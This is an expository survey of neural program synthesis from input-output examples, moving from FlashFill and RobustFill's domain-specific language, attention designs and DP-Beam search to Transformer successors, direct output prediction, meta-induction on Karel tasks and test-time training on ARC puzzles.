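# Neural program synthesis from input-output examples: programs in a domain-specific language compared with end-to-end neural models

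## The task: finding a program from examples

Programming by example is the task of inferring a program, or at least its behaviour, from a few inputs paired with the outputs a user wants. For example, a user fills in two or three rows of a spreadsheet column, and the system fills in the rest. The task is a form of program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do. Examples are easy to supply, but they leave most of the program's behaviour unspecified. Research on the problem goes back to the 1970s, and researchers began applying neural networks to it in the mid-2010s.

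Much of the neural work takes its problem from FlashFill, a feature of Excel since the 2013 version. Gantenbein, in *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, traces it to a flight in December 2009, when a fellow passenger asked the Microsoft researcher Sumit Gulwani how to merge columns of first and last names. Gulwani did not know, and went to read the Excel help forums. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) reports that people there mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. An expert would reply with a program, the user would try it, and a day or two later the user would return with a row on which it failed. Gulwani's system did the expert's job, usually needed one to four rounds of examples, and answered each in under a tenth of a second on average. FlashFill is still on by default in Excel for Windows, according to Microsoft's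 support page. Excel also has a successor, Formula by Example, which returns an editable formula, whereas FlashFill returns fixed text (Solodkin, 2023, *More on Formula by Example*).

### The formal problem

A task consists of observed examples (I₁, O₁), …, (Iₙ, Oₙ) and a language L, the set of all programs the system may return. A program P in L is consistent if P(Iᵢ) = Oᵢ for every i, which the system can check by running P. To succeed, P must also produce the correct output for every held-out input I′₁, …, I′ₘ, so that P(I′ⱼ) = O′ⱼ for all j, though the system never sees those outputs. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) defines the problem this way, and *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017), which made FlashFill tasks a standard test for neural networks, uses essentially the same definition. The *RobustFill* test set holds 205 tasks from real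 Excel spreadsheets, each with four observed pairs and six held out. A system solves a task only if all six held-out outputs are exactly right, and its generalisation accuracy is the share of tasks it solves.

The language L is usually a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one kind of task, because a smaller language shortens the search. *Narcissus* (2026) notes that it is much easier to check a candidate program against the examples than to find one that passes, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their size. The RobustFill language has about 30 million distinct expressions, so there are roughly 8 × 10²⁹ ways of joining four of them. However, a smaller language cannot express solutions to some tasks. Li and Ellis describe a DSL as hard-coded knowledge, in which the engineer guesses which programs are promising and gives up everything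 else a general-purpose language could compute.

### One task worked through

Devlin and colleagues open their paper with a column of untidy names that a user wants as surname, comma, first name. They printed two of the outputs with deliberate typos ("Smith, Jhn" and "LEe, Frank"), because tolerance of such noise is one of their subjects. Without the typos, and with the rows in a different order, the task is this:

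| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| DOUG Q. Macklin | Macklin, Doug |
| Laura Jane Jones | Jones, Laura |
| john Smith | Smith, John |
| Frank Lee (123) | Lee, Frank |
| Steve P. Green (9) | ? |

A program in their language that does the job joins four expressions end to end:

```
GetToken(Alpha, -1)
","
" "
ToCase(Proper, GetToken(Alpha, 1))
```

`GetToken(Alpha, -1)` returns the last unbroken run of letters in the input. The next two expressions are constants, a comma and a space. The final expression takes the first run of letters and puts it in proper case, with a capital followed by small letters. In "DOUG Q. Macklin", the runs of letters are "DOUG", "Q" and "Macklin", so the four expressions give "Macklin", ",", " " and "Doug", which join to "Macklin, Doug". On the new name "Steve P. Green (9)", the program returns "Green, Steve", leaving out the 9 because it is not a letter. Program length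 is the number of subprograms, and each expression is one subprogram, so this program has length four.

### Why fitting the examples is not enough

If the user had filled in only the rows for Smith, Macklin and Jones, the first expression of the program could be changed to `GetFrom(" ")`, which returns everything after the last space, and the program would still reproduce all three rows. On Steve Green, though, it would return "(9), Steve". The row for Frank Lee would rule out the altered program because it has something after the surname, but a user who does not know how the system works has no particular reason to choose that row.

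Devlin and colleagues call consistency with the examples a necessary but not a sufficient condition, and one of their own model's failures shows why. The model had to write a program that rewrites international phone numbers with dots. All four observed examples had two-digit country codes (+32, +90 and +44 twice), and its program took the first two digits as the code. The program fitted all four examples, but it turned +386 into 38 and +1 617 into 16.617. How often this happens depends on the tasks. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested programs on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver must infer from a few pairs of coloured grids how to turn one grid into the other. About 9% of the sampled programs that fitted the examples gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

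More examples shrink the problem without removing it, since any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs that differ elsewhere. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, write the situation as Bayesian inference. Let p⁰(P) be the prior, the plausibility of program P before any examples arrive, and let D be the examples. Then

p(P | D) = p⁰(P) · [P fits D] / Σ_Q p⁰(Q) · [Q fits D],

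where the square bracket is 1 if the program reproduces every example and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over all programs Q. Examples therefore only strike programs out. If two programs both survive, the odds between them are exactly what they were at the start. Whatever makes a system prefer "last word" to "everything after the last space" has to come from elsewhere: from the design of the language, from a ranking rule, or from the probabilities of a trained network. FlashFill relies heavily on ranking. Gantenbein quotes Gulwani on turning "Rick Rashid" into "Rashid, R.", where the R could be the initial of either name.

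Chan and Cotterell also bound how often a program that fits the examples can be wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ over N randomly chosen inputs, every program P that agrees with the intended one on all N is wrong on at most a fraction (ln(1/p⁰(P)) + ln(1/δ)) / N of inputs, where p⁰(P) is the prior probability of P. For a program with a prior of one in a million and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an error rate below 10% takes 169 random examples. With four examples the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. This is a worst-case bound, and practical systems do far better because their preferences resemble those of their users.

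People are also not especially good at choosing examples. Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, asked 39 volunteers to teach six simple list operations with up to ten examples each, and gave the examples to five synthesis systems. One volunteer illustrated "return the last element" with two lists of length four, and a system learned "return the fourth element", which was simpler to express. For "is this list sorted?", none of the 14 volunteers without a computing background, and only 3 of the 25 with one, gave examples from which any system learned a perfectly accurate program. An expert's examples worked for all six operations. The volunteers got no feedback, though, whereas a FlashFill user can see a wrong row on the screen and correct it.

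### The parts of a neural synthesiser

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little, over many cases, to move the output towards a known right answer. The networks discussed here treat text as a series of tokens, such as characters or function names, and most have two parts. The encoder turns the examples into vectors, which are lists of numbers, with one vector for each token. The decoder writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one, which becomes part of the input to the next step. The probability of a whole program is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. RobustFill used recurrent networks, which process a sequence in order, for both parts. Later systems, such as the one in *Compositional Generalization and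 Decomposition in Neural Program Synthesis* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2022), use the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

Attention lets the decoder use all of the encoder's vectors instead of a single summary of the whole input. Kant's survey *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) presents it as the solution to the bottleneck that a single summary creates. Before each step, the network scores every encoder vector against the decoder's current state, converts the scores into nonnegative weights that sum to one, and gives the decoder the weighted average of the vectors. When the decoder is about to write `GetToken(Alpha, -1)`, for instance, useful weights would fall mostly on the letters of "Macklin" in the input and in the output.

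The most probable first token does not always begin the most probable program. Suppose the decoder starts the name program with "third word" at probability 0.6 or "last word" at 0.4, and the best completion has probability 0.5 after "third word" and 0.9 after "last word". Taking the most probable token at every step gives a program of probability 0.30 and misses the one of probability 0.36. Beam search addresses this by keeping the k most probable partial answers at each step, where k is the beam size. Here, k = 2 would find the better program. When the answers are programs, the system can also run all k finished candidates on the observed examples and return the most probable one that fits.

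Training needs far more tasks than anyone has collected. Devlin and colleagues had a few hundred real FlashFill tasks at most, so they generated their own. They drew a random program of up to ten expressions, generated random input strings on which it would run without an error, and ran it to get the outputs. One such program turns "Ud 9:25, JV3 Obb" into "2525, JV3 ObbUd92" by joining the third alphanumeric token, everything after the colon, and the first four letters or digits. Training then raises the probability that the decoder assigns to the drawn program when the encoder receives the input-output pairs. This method can produce unlimited tasks with known solutions, but they don't resemble what people type into spreadsheets.

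### Three meanings of "generalisation"

In the name task, a program found from four rows generalises if it also gives the right output for the fifth. Generalisation accuracy measures this ability to handle new inputs of the same task. Every system has to generalise in this way, whether or not it contains a neural network.

A trained network also has to handle tasks it was not trained on, even when they are of a familiar kind. The phone-number task is new to a network trained on random strings, but the program that solves it uses known functions in a familiar arrangement. Hand-written search largely avoids this problem because, as Li and Ellis point out, classic symbolic methods make no statistical assumptions about the tasks they are given.

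Finding the program is harder still when it must be built differently from those in training. In *ExeDec* (2023), Shi and colleagues test several versions of this: programs longer than any in the training set, known operations in new combinations, and an operation that appeared in training only by itself. To test length, they train on programs of one to six subprograms in the RobustFill language and test on programs of seven to ten. The name program, at length four, is within the training range. A network could solve nearly every task of that length and still fail on tasks that need seven subprograms, so a high score on one kind of generalization is no evidence about the others.

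### Four approaches, and a word with two uses

RobustFill is the standard example of a network that writes a program in a DSL, which the computer then runs. The same paper also tried direct output prediction, in which a network produces "Green, Steve" character by character without writing a program. DeepCoder (2016) uses a network to predict which functions the program probably contains and a conventional search to assemble it. *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis* (2025) also distinguishes networks that guide a search from networks that predict the program's tokens directly. The newest approach is to give the examples to a general-purpose language model, ask for code in a language such as Python, and discard the programs that do not fit the examples.

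The approaches differ most in what can be checked. Three of them produce a program, which the system can run on the observed examples and reject if it fails. Direct prediction produces only an answer, which cannot be checked this way, but because it writes no program, it needs no DSL and always returns an answer. Kant gives the example of Alice showing Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81), after which Bob answers 100 for 10. However many further numbers Bob gets right, Alice cannot be sure he has learned the rule until he states it as x². The approaches also differ in how much they depend on a restricted language, how well they handle large programs or programs longer than those in training, and how much accuracy they lose when moving from generated tasks to real ones. Systems that write programs can use either a sequence decoder, which writes token by token, or a tree decoder, which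 expands a syntax tree rule by rule.

The word "induction" has two meanings in these papers. Devlin and colleagues and Kant use "program induction" for predicting the output directly. In the ARC literature, including *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), Li, Hu and colleagues' paper and *Exactness at Inference* (2026), induction means finding a program or function and applying it, and predicting the output directly is called "transduction". Both uses appear in papers from 2026. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* defines program induction as predicting the output for a new input, while Chan and Cotterell use the term for recovering the program.

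## Training a network to write programs in a small language

FlashFill searches for programs using handwritten rules. It breaks an output such as "Macklin, Doug" into pieces and looks for an expression that produces each one. To do this quickly, it has to run functions backwards. For example, given the piece "Macklin" and the function `GetToken`, a rule identifies that extracting the last run of letters from the input would produce that piece. Devlin and colleagues call this backwards knowledge inverse function semantics. Without it, a search cannot reject unfinished expressions, so it has to try many millions of finished ones. Other rules discard unpromising candidates and rank the rest.

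Singh, Devlin and colleagues, in *Deep Learning for Program Synthesis*, object that such rules take years to write, make the language hard to extend and fail when an example contains a typo. Singh and Kohli (2017), in *AP*, add that a hand-written synthesiser does not improve as it solves tasks, and that its designers have to keep the language small enough to search. Both pieces propose using generated tasks to learn how to work backwards. These tasks are easy to make because functions are easy to run forwards.

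Training a network should make it possible to support a new language with new training data and no new search rules. Singh and Kohli tried this with a single network design and two languages, one similar to FlashFill's and one made up of 107 ready-made functions, some of which look things up. For example, `GetAirportCode(GetCity(v))` turns "Los Angeles, CA" into "LAX". They describe the results as preliminary. Someone still has to write the functions and a generator that samples valid programs and inputs on which they run. The generator is harder to write for languages with variables, because it must define each variable before using it.

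### The language

Every expression in a RobustFill program works on the original input, not on the output of an earlier expression. The simplest expression is a constant, which is always a single character, so the comma and the space in the name program count as two expressions.

Two functions extract a piece of the input. `SubStr(k₁, k₂)` cuts by position, counting from the left, or from the right if the number is negative. `GetSpan(r₁, i₁, y₁, r₂, i₂, y₂)` cuts by pattern. The piece runs from the i₁-th match of pattern r₁ to the i₂-th match of r₂, and y₁ and y₂ specify whether to cut at the start or the end of each match. A pattern is a type of text (such as a number or a word in capitals), a punctuation mark, or a space. For example, `GetSpan("(", 1, End, ")", 1, Start)` extracts "123" from "Frank Lee (123)".

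The remaining functions pick out tokens, change case, trim spaces or replace one punctuation mark with another. They can also take the result of another function as their input, but only one level deep. One of the real spreadsheet tasks turns "Earth Fire Wind Water Sun" into "Earth,Fire,Wind,Water.Sun", and the network solved it with this program:

```
Replace(" ", ",", GetSpan(Proper, 1, Start, Proper, 4, End))
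"."
GetToken(Proper, -1)
```

`GetSpan` takes everything from the first capitalised word to the end of the fourth, and `Replace` turns the spaces in that text into commas. The program then adds a full stop and the last capitalised word.

Together, these functions give the language 30 million distinct expressions. Devlin and colleagues estimate that adding `GetSpan` makes the search space ten times as large, but about a fifth of the test tasks cannot be solved without it.

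### Making the training data

To draw a training program, the generator first picks its length and then draws each expression independently. One program it drew was

```
GetToken(AllCaps, -2, GetSpan(AllCaps, 1, Start, AllCaps, 5, Start))
```

which takes the text from the first all-capitals token up to the fifth, and returns the second-last all-capitals token in that stretch. The program fails on an input with fewer than five such tokens. Simple rules therefore work out what each program requires of its input, and the generator produces random characters that meet the requirement. Here it produced strings such as "VXO.OMQDK.JC-OAR,HZGH-DJKC", for which the program returns "JC". The generator discards a sample if the output is empty or longer than 100 characters.

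Training took 2 million updates, each on 128 new programs with four input-output pairs apiece. In total, the network trained on 256 million programs and about a billion pairs, which took roughly 24 hours on two graphics processors. This was still a tiny fraction of the possible programs, since there are about 9 × 10¹⁴ with two expressions, of which 256 million draws would cover fewer than one in a million, and longer programs are far more numerous. The network therefore cannot solve new tasks by memorizing old ones and has to recombine what it has learned about individual functions. Devlin and colleagues argue that random strings are good enough for training because the network learns what the functions do, which is the same for a random string and for a column of surnames.

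Singh and Kohli point out that training the network to reproduce the drawn program penalises correct programs written differently. `ToCase(Lower, SubStr(1, 3))` and `ToCase(Lower, GetFirst(Char, 3))` both turn "January" into "jan", but if the generator drew one of them, training treats the other as a mistake. Grading programs by their outputs would be fairer but would make training harder, because the network would get no feedback until it had finished a whole program.

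### Reading the examples

RobustFill uses LSTMs, recurrent networks with a memory that helps them carry information across long sequences. One LSTM reads the input string, another reads the output string, and a third writes the program. The first two read one character at a time, with a vocabulary of the 95 printable ASCII characters.

The third LSTM, the decoder, has a vocabulary of 430 tokens for function names, parameter values, and markers for joining expressions and ending the program. Where a function has few possible parameters, it and its parameters form a single token, so the final expression of the name program, `ToCase(Proper, GetToken(Alpha, 1))`, is two tokens long. `SubStr` and `GetSpan` have too many possible parameters for this, so each parameter gets its own token.

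Devlin and colleagues compared four ways of connecting the three LSTMs:

- **Basic sequence-to-sequence.** The final state of the input reader becomes the starting state of the output reader, whose final state becomes the starting state of the decoder. This design has the bottleneck that attention removes.
- **Attention-A.** The output reader attends to the input string, and the decoder attends to the output string. Swapping the two strings made the results significantly worse. This makes sense in a language where the program builds the output from left to right.
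- **Attention-B.** The decoder attends to both strings at every step.
- **Attention-C.** This is Attention-B with readers that go through each string in both directions, so that the vector for a character also reflects the text after it.

Attention-B and Attention-C use what Devlin and colleagues call double attention. Let h′ be the decoder's state after the previous step, x its current input, Sᴬ the vectors for the characters of the output string, and Sᴮ the vectors for the characters of the input string. One step of the decoder is then

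sᴬ = Attention(h′, x, Sᴬ)

sᴮ = Attention(h′, x, sᴬ, Sᴮ)

h = LSTM(h′, x, sᴬ, sᴮ)

The second line includes sᴬ, so the decoder first finds the relevant part of the output and then uses it to decide where to look in the input. Before the first token of the name program, for instance, the weights in the first line should fall on "Macklin" in "Macklin, Doug". The second line can then search "DOUG Q. Macklin" for the same letters and find them at the end, which is evidence for "last word". With a single attention step over the output, the decoder would have to rely on whatever the output reader had already recorded about the input.

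### Combining several examples

So far this describes one input-output pair, but a user may supply two pairs or ten, and their order should not matter. RobustFill handles this with late pooling. Every pair gets its own copy of the three LSTMs, and all copies share the same parameters. At step i of writing the program, the copy for pair j has a state hⱼᵢ, which is a list of 512 numbers. The network combines these states as follows:

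mᵢ = maxⱼ tanh(W hⱼᵢ)

yᵢ = Softmax(V mᵢ)

The network learns the matrices W and V, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Each of the 512 numbers in mᵢ is the largest that any pair produced at that position. V turns mᵢ into one score for each of the 430 program tokens, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A maximum works for any number of values in any order, so the same network can take any number of pairs.

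Taking the maximum also lets a single row rule out a function. Of the four observed names, only "Frank Lee (123)" rules out `GetFrom(" ")`, which returns everything after the last space. If one of the 512 numbers came to represent "this function does not fit", the copy for Frank Lee could raise it, and the maximum would stay high whatever the other three copies produced.

Pooling the examples late lets the decoder attend to the characters of each one. R3NN, an earlier neural system that wrote string programs as trees, merged the examples before it began writing the program, so its decoder had no separate vectors for the characters of each example.

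In all of these designs, the network receives only the observed pairs. It does not receive other inputs, such as "Steve P. Green (9)", although in a spreadsheet the rest of the column is available from the start. Devlin and colleagues mention using these inputs as a possible extension.

### Choosing a program

When several of the k finished programs reproduce every observed output, RobustFill returns the most probable one. Devlin and colleagues tried other rules, such as choosing the shortest, but these did no better. The network learned its probabilities from randomly generated programs, so they reflect how often the generator would produce each program, which may differ from how often spreadsheet users would want it.

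In ordinary beam search, a candidate can go wrong in its first expression and still take up one of the k places until the end. DP-Beam, Devlin and colleagues' variant, removes such candidates early by running the partial program on the observed inputs whenever the decoder completes an expression. It drops a candidate if the wanted output for any row does not begin with the text produced so far. The table shows this on two rows of the name task, where the wanted outputs are "Macklin, Doug" and "Lee, Frank".

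| Partial program | On "DOUG Q. Macklin" | On "Frank Lee (123)" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GetToken(Alpha, 1)` | "DOUG" | "Frank" | dropped |
| `GetFrom(" ")` | "Macklin" | "(123)" | dropped |
| `GetToken(Alpha, -1)` | "Macklin" | "Lee" | kept |
| `GetToken(Alpha, -1)`, `" "` | "Macklin " | "Lee " | dropped |
| `GetToken(Alpha, -1)`, `","` | "Macklin," | "Lee," | kept |
| `GetToken(Alpha, -1)`, `","`, `" "`, `GetToken(Alpha, 1)` | "Macklin, DOUG" | "Lee, Frank" | dropped |

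The test never drops a program that could still succeed, because later expressions only add text after the "(123)" and cannot change it. The test assumes that the examples are correct, so a typo in one output would eliminate the intended program. Devlin and colleagues therefore went back to ordinary beam search for their experiments with typos.

DP-Beam also reintroduces a little of the hand-written knowledge that the network was supposed to replace, and it does not work for every language. In DeepCoder's list language, each line transforms an earlier result. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. It turns [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4], but after the first line the list is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], which does not show whether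 the program is heading toward the correct output.

### Accuracy on real spreadsheet tasks

On the 205 real spreadsheet tasks, the networks reached these generalisation accuracies:

| System | Beam size 100 | Beam size 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence-to-sequence | 51% | 56% |
| Attention-C | 83% | 86% |
| Attention-C with DP-Beam | 89% | 92% |

The best earlier neural result on these tasks was R3NN's 34%, compared with 92% for Devlin and colleagues' network. They acknowledge that part of this gap is due to their richer language. FlashFill, as shipped in Excel 2016, also scored 92%, but its developers had built it by hand using these same tasks, whereas the network had trained only on random strings.

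Attention made by far the largest difference. All three attention designs beat the basic network by roughly 25 points or more. Devlin and colleagues credit Attention-B and Attention-C with a further 2 to 5 points each. That may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper they report 81% for Attention-A at beam size 100, which leaves only 2 points for the two refinements together, or about four of the 205 tasks.

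DP-Beam added 6 percentage points at both beam sizes. With a beam size of 100, it scored 89%, compared with 86% for ordinary beam search with a beam size of 1000, so checking partial programs helped more than using a beam ten times as large. With a beam size of 100, DP-Beam took about 0.3 seconds per task on one graphics processor, which is fast enough for a spreadsheet.

With a beam size of 1, where the network proposes a single program, only about half of the programs reproduced even the four observed examples. Devlin and colleagues conclude that the network's learned model of the functions is "still far from perfect". A correct program is often among the network's best hundred guesses, and the interpreter picks it out by running the programs exactly.

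On some tasks, no program among those hundred fits the examples. In one of the failures that Devlin and colleagues print, the input is a list exported from some other software, such as "102;#Excel;#14;#Meetings;#55;#OneNote;#155;#Word", and the wanted output is "Excel-Meetings-OneNote-Word". The network's closest attempt returned "Excel-Meetings". The language can express the answer, though, and in seven expressions, which is within the range of lengths seen in training:

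```
GetSpan("#", 1, End, ";", 2, Start)
"-"
GetSpan("#", 3, End, ";", 4, Start)
"-"
GetSpan("#", 5, End, ";", -2, Start)
"-"
GetFrom("#")
```

The three `GetSpan` calls alone take 21 tokens, and one wrong number in any of them makes the output wrong. A rule-based search could find each piece separately, but the decoder has to generate all of them correctly in a single sequence.

### From recurrent networks to Transformers

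Later systems still generated programs with beam search and checked them against the examples, but they replaced the LSTMs with Transformers. This change does little by itself. Hong, Dohan and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Programmer*, trained LSTM and Transformer versions of RobustFill on about 25 million generated tasks. At beam sizes of 1, 10 and 100, the LSTM version solved 45%, 49% and 61% of new generated tasks, and the Transformer version solved 47%, 51% and 61%. They counted a task as solved if a program fitted the given examples, which is easier than also getting held-out outputs right.

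Changing the search helped more. Hong and colleagues' own system writes a short plan before it writes the program. The plan is a sequence of symbols from a small alphabet, whose meanings the system learns by compressing the training programs into such sequences. One task turns "Mark,Ben,Sam 510" into "510:M.B.S.", and the system's plan repeats one symbol three times, once for each initial with its full stop. The plain Transformer failed on this task. At the same three beam sizes, the planning system reached 51%, 57% and 68%. When it was limited to one plan per task, its accuracy at beam size 10 fell from 57% to 52%, close to the plain Transformer's, so most of the gain came from trying several plans.

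Other Transformer results are much higher. In *ExeDec*, Shi and colleagues report 83.7% at beam size 1 and 90.9% at beam size 10 for a plain Transformer on the RobustFill language with a few added functions. Their network was larger, but their tasks were also easier, with programs of at most six expressions and inputs of at most 20 characters, compared with ten expressions and 100 characters for Hong and colleagues. Shi and colleagues also retrained the planning system, which went from the 57% in its original paper to 76%. They attribute the gain to their version's larger size, although the easier tasks probably helped too. Devlin and colleagues left most of their results on generated tasks out of the main paper because whoever writes the generator can make the test as easy or as hard as they like. None of these Transformer figures can be compared with the 92% on real spreadsheets.

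The new networks also differ in how they combine examples. Hong and colleagues kept late pooling, with a separate state for each input-output pair and a maximum taken over them. Shi and colleagues instead used an encoder that processes each pair with double attention, in which the output string attends to the input string, and then places the results for all pairs side by side. The decoder can attend to all of them at once, so it can compare pairs with each other instead of receiving only the pooled maximum.

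Shi and colleagues also built on the idea behind DP-Beam. After each expression, their system removes the text produced so far from the front of the target and gives the network only what is left. Once the name program has written "Macklin,", only " Doug" remains to be produced. Zenkner and colleagues used the same procedure with small Transformers trained from scratch. With a beam size of 10, they solved 94% of generated tasks with up to six expressions, where a program had to be correct on a held-out pair as well as the observed ones.

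Zenkner and colleagues then changed how they trained their system, in which one network proposes the next piece of output and another writes the expression for it. They trained the first network to propose pieces that the second can easily write expressions for. This raised accuracy from 66.5% to 73.6% on DeepCoder's list tasks but made no difference on RobustFill's string tasks. They had predicted no improvement on the string tasks because each expression in the string language has to produce the next stretch of the output, so the pieces can be solved in only one order. List tasks have many possible intermediate results, and the network has to choose among them.

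## Predicting the outputs without writing a program

A spreadsheet user wants the rest of the column filled in and usually has no use for the program that fills it. Devlin and colleagues make this point in *RobustFill*. Their direct predictor reads the four observed input-output pairs and one new input, then writes only the new output. Any rule it follows exists only in its weights and activations.

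The main attraction of predicting outputs directly is that it avoids having to search for a program or design a domain-specific language. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, describe that design work as laborious and say it may have to be repeated for each new domain. A network might also learn rules that no domain-specific language expresses. Devlin, Bunel and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Program Meta-Induction*, imagine a user who steers a drone around the edge of a forest, photographs any deer and flies home. A few such flights are easy to record, but a program for them would need an expression for "deer".

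Models that predict outputs directly still tend to depend on a domain-specific language, because their training data is generated from one. *RobustFill* trained its direct predictor on the same generated pairs as its program-writing model. The predictor was not given the underlying programs, but every rule in its training data was one the language could express. A direct predictor avoids this dependence only when its examples come from another source, such as drone flights or handmade puzzles.

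### One network for each task

Early researchers gave a network a single algorithm to learn and as many examples of it as it needed. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, attached a memory to a network, in the form of a table M whose rows are storage locations. An ordinary program reads one row at a time. That is an all-or-nothing choice, and training works by small adjustments, so their network reads a blend of rows instead:

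r = Σᵢ w(i) M(i)

The weights w(i) are nonnegative and sum to one, so r is a weighted average of the rows. A small change in the weights makes a small change in r, so training can gradually shift the weight until the network reads almost entirely from the right row. Networks of this kind learned to copy and sort sequences from input-output examples alone.

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, dropped the separate memory. Their Neural GPU writes the whole input into a grid of vectors, then applies the same small update to every position at once, as many times as the input is long. With about 30,000 parameters, it learned to multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. An LSTM with attention, trained on addition for comparison, was right every time at 20 bits, 73% of the time at 25 and never at 100.

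They also trained 729 versions for each task, with different settings and random starting points, and usually only a few of these worked at 2,000 bits. Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, later found that a network with near-perfect results on 100-digit decimal multiplication could compute 2 × 2 but fail when each 2 had a long run of zeros in front of it, which would not affect a written multiplication program.

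Each of these networks learns a single task. A new task requires training from scratch on a practically unlimited supply of examples, but a spreadsheet user provides perhaps four.

### Sharing what is learned across tasks

*Neural Program Meta-Induction* trains one network on a family of tasks. The tasks come from Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and puts down markers. Karel has loops and conditions, and its grids vary in size, so a memorised list of moves will not solve a task.

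The network receives five solved grids and one new input grid. It encodes each solved pair separately, merges the encodings by taking their maximum, as RobustFill does, and then predicts how the new grid will change. For example, it might predict that the robot moves one row and two columns, ends up facing south and leaves two markers. During training, each task comes with six pairs, and one chosen at random supplies the new grid. After training on a million such tasks, the network can attempt an unfamiliar task without further training. Devlin, Bunel and colleagues call this meta-induction, because the network learns how to learn a task from examples.

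They compared it with three alternatives on 25 new tasks, using 100 test grids for each task. The table gives their advice on when to use each method.

| Method | What it needs beforehand | Examples of the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-induction | 100,000 or more related tasks, at least 5 examples each | 1 to 20 |
| Meta-induction, then further training on the new task | The same | 20 to 100 |
| Further training of a network built for one related task | One or more related tasks, at least 1,000 examples each | 1,000 to 10,000 |
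| Training from scratch on the new task | Nothing | More than 10,000 |

Programming by example falls almost entirely in the top row. With 1,000 or more examples, the ranking reverses, and the network trained on a million tasks became a worse starting point than random parameters. Devlin, Bunel and colleagues suggest that it had learned to represent a vast family of tasks moderately well, but not to do any one of them precisely.

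These results are limited evidence about spreadsheets for two reasons. The accuracy figures count each grid separately, whereas generalisation accuracy requires every held-out output of a task to be right. The method also needs many training tasks, and its accuracy fell markedly with 100,000 instead of a million. Only a generator can supply that many, and this one produced random Karel programs, so the examples again depended on a domain-specific language.

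### Training on the puzzle itself

The ARC puzzles come without a generator. People made only about a thousand of them by hand, each with its own rule. A solver gets two or three example pairs of grids and may submit two answers for each test grid. Since there are too few puzzles for a network to learn the whole family in advance, researchers use test-time training, in which the network trains on the test puzzles' own example pairs, with the test outputs hidden.

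*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by a developer who publishes as mvakde, describes an ordinary eight-layer Transformer that solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzle set. (ARC-AGI-2 is its harder successor from 2025.) Training the model from random parameters and running it took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, which would cost 67 cents to rent for that time. An earlier four-layer version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, reached 27.5%.

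Each pair of grids becomes a single sequence of tokens, with the input before the output. The vocabulary has 14 tokens, of which ten represent colours and four mark the start and end of the sequence, the end of a row and the boundary between the two grids. Flattening a grid hides which cells are neighbours, so every token also carries three coordinates. Two give its position in the grid and the third gives its layer, which is 1 for the input grid and 3 for the output grid. Input and output cells in the same place therefore differ only in their layer coordinate. In a puzzle that turns red cells blue, the network has to use the input cell at the same position, and in one that mirrors the grid, it has to use the input cell at the mirrored position.

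Each puzzle also has its own learned vector, which the model adds to every token in that puzzle's sequences. When the model predicts an output, it receives the test grid and this vector but not the example pairs. Its information about the puzzle's rule must therefore come from the vector and the shared parameters, which were set during training.

The model trains on the example pairs from all the puzzles together, plus altered copies of them. Rotating or reflecting both grids of a pair, or swapping colours consistently in both, gives a new pair that follows essentially the same rule. The earlier version used eight orientations and 100 recolourings, for 800 variants of each pair, and the later one needed far fewer. To answer a puzzle, the model solves many altered copies of the test grid, undoes the alteration in each answer, and submits the two most common results.

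mvakde removed parts of the system to see what mattered. With ordinary one-dimensional positions, the score fell from 44% to 24%, and without the puzzle vectors it also fell to 24%. Training on each puzzle separately gave 20%. This last figure agrees with CompressARC, a model with 76,000 parameters that trains on nothing but the puzzle in front of it and also scores 20%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the competition. So about half of the 44% seems to depend on learning from other puzzles.

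Critics objected that training on all the test puzzles at once is unrealistic, and mvakde accepts the objection as fair but not decisive. The complaint that the model trains on the test answers is wrong, because those stay hidden.

Larger networks do better with the same method. In *arc tiny transformer models*, a 50-million-parameter Transformer solves 9% of the puzzles before test-time training and 47.75% after it, with voting over 128 altered copies. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) treats the grids as images and reaches 60.4% with a standard image-processing network trained only on ARC data. Large language models have since saturated both puzzle sets, so these small models are now interesting for how much they learn from a thousand puzzles.

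### Recursive models

Two models from 2025 reached similar scores by running a small network repeatedly on its own results. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a design inspired by ideas about the brain. A fast module updates its state several times, then a slow module updates once from the result, and the slow module's state gives the output grid. This process repeats from the resulting states up to 16 times. Training corrects the network's answer after each pass, and another output learns to predict when to stop. With 27 million parameters and voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, the model scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A plain Transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, scored 21%.

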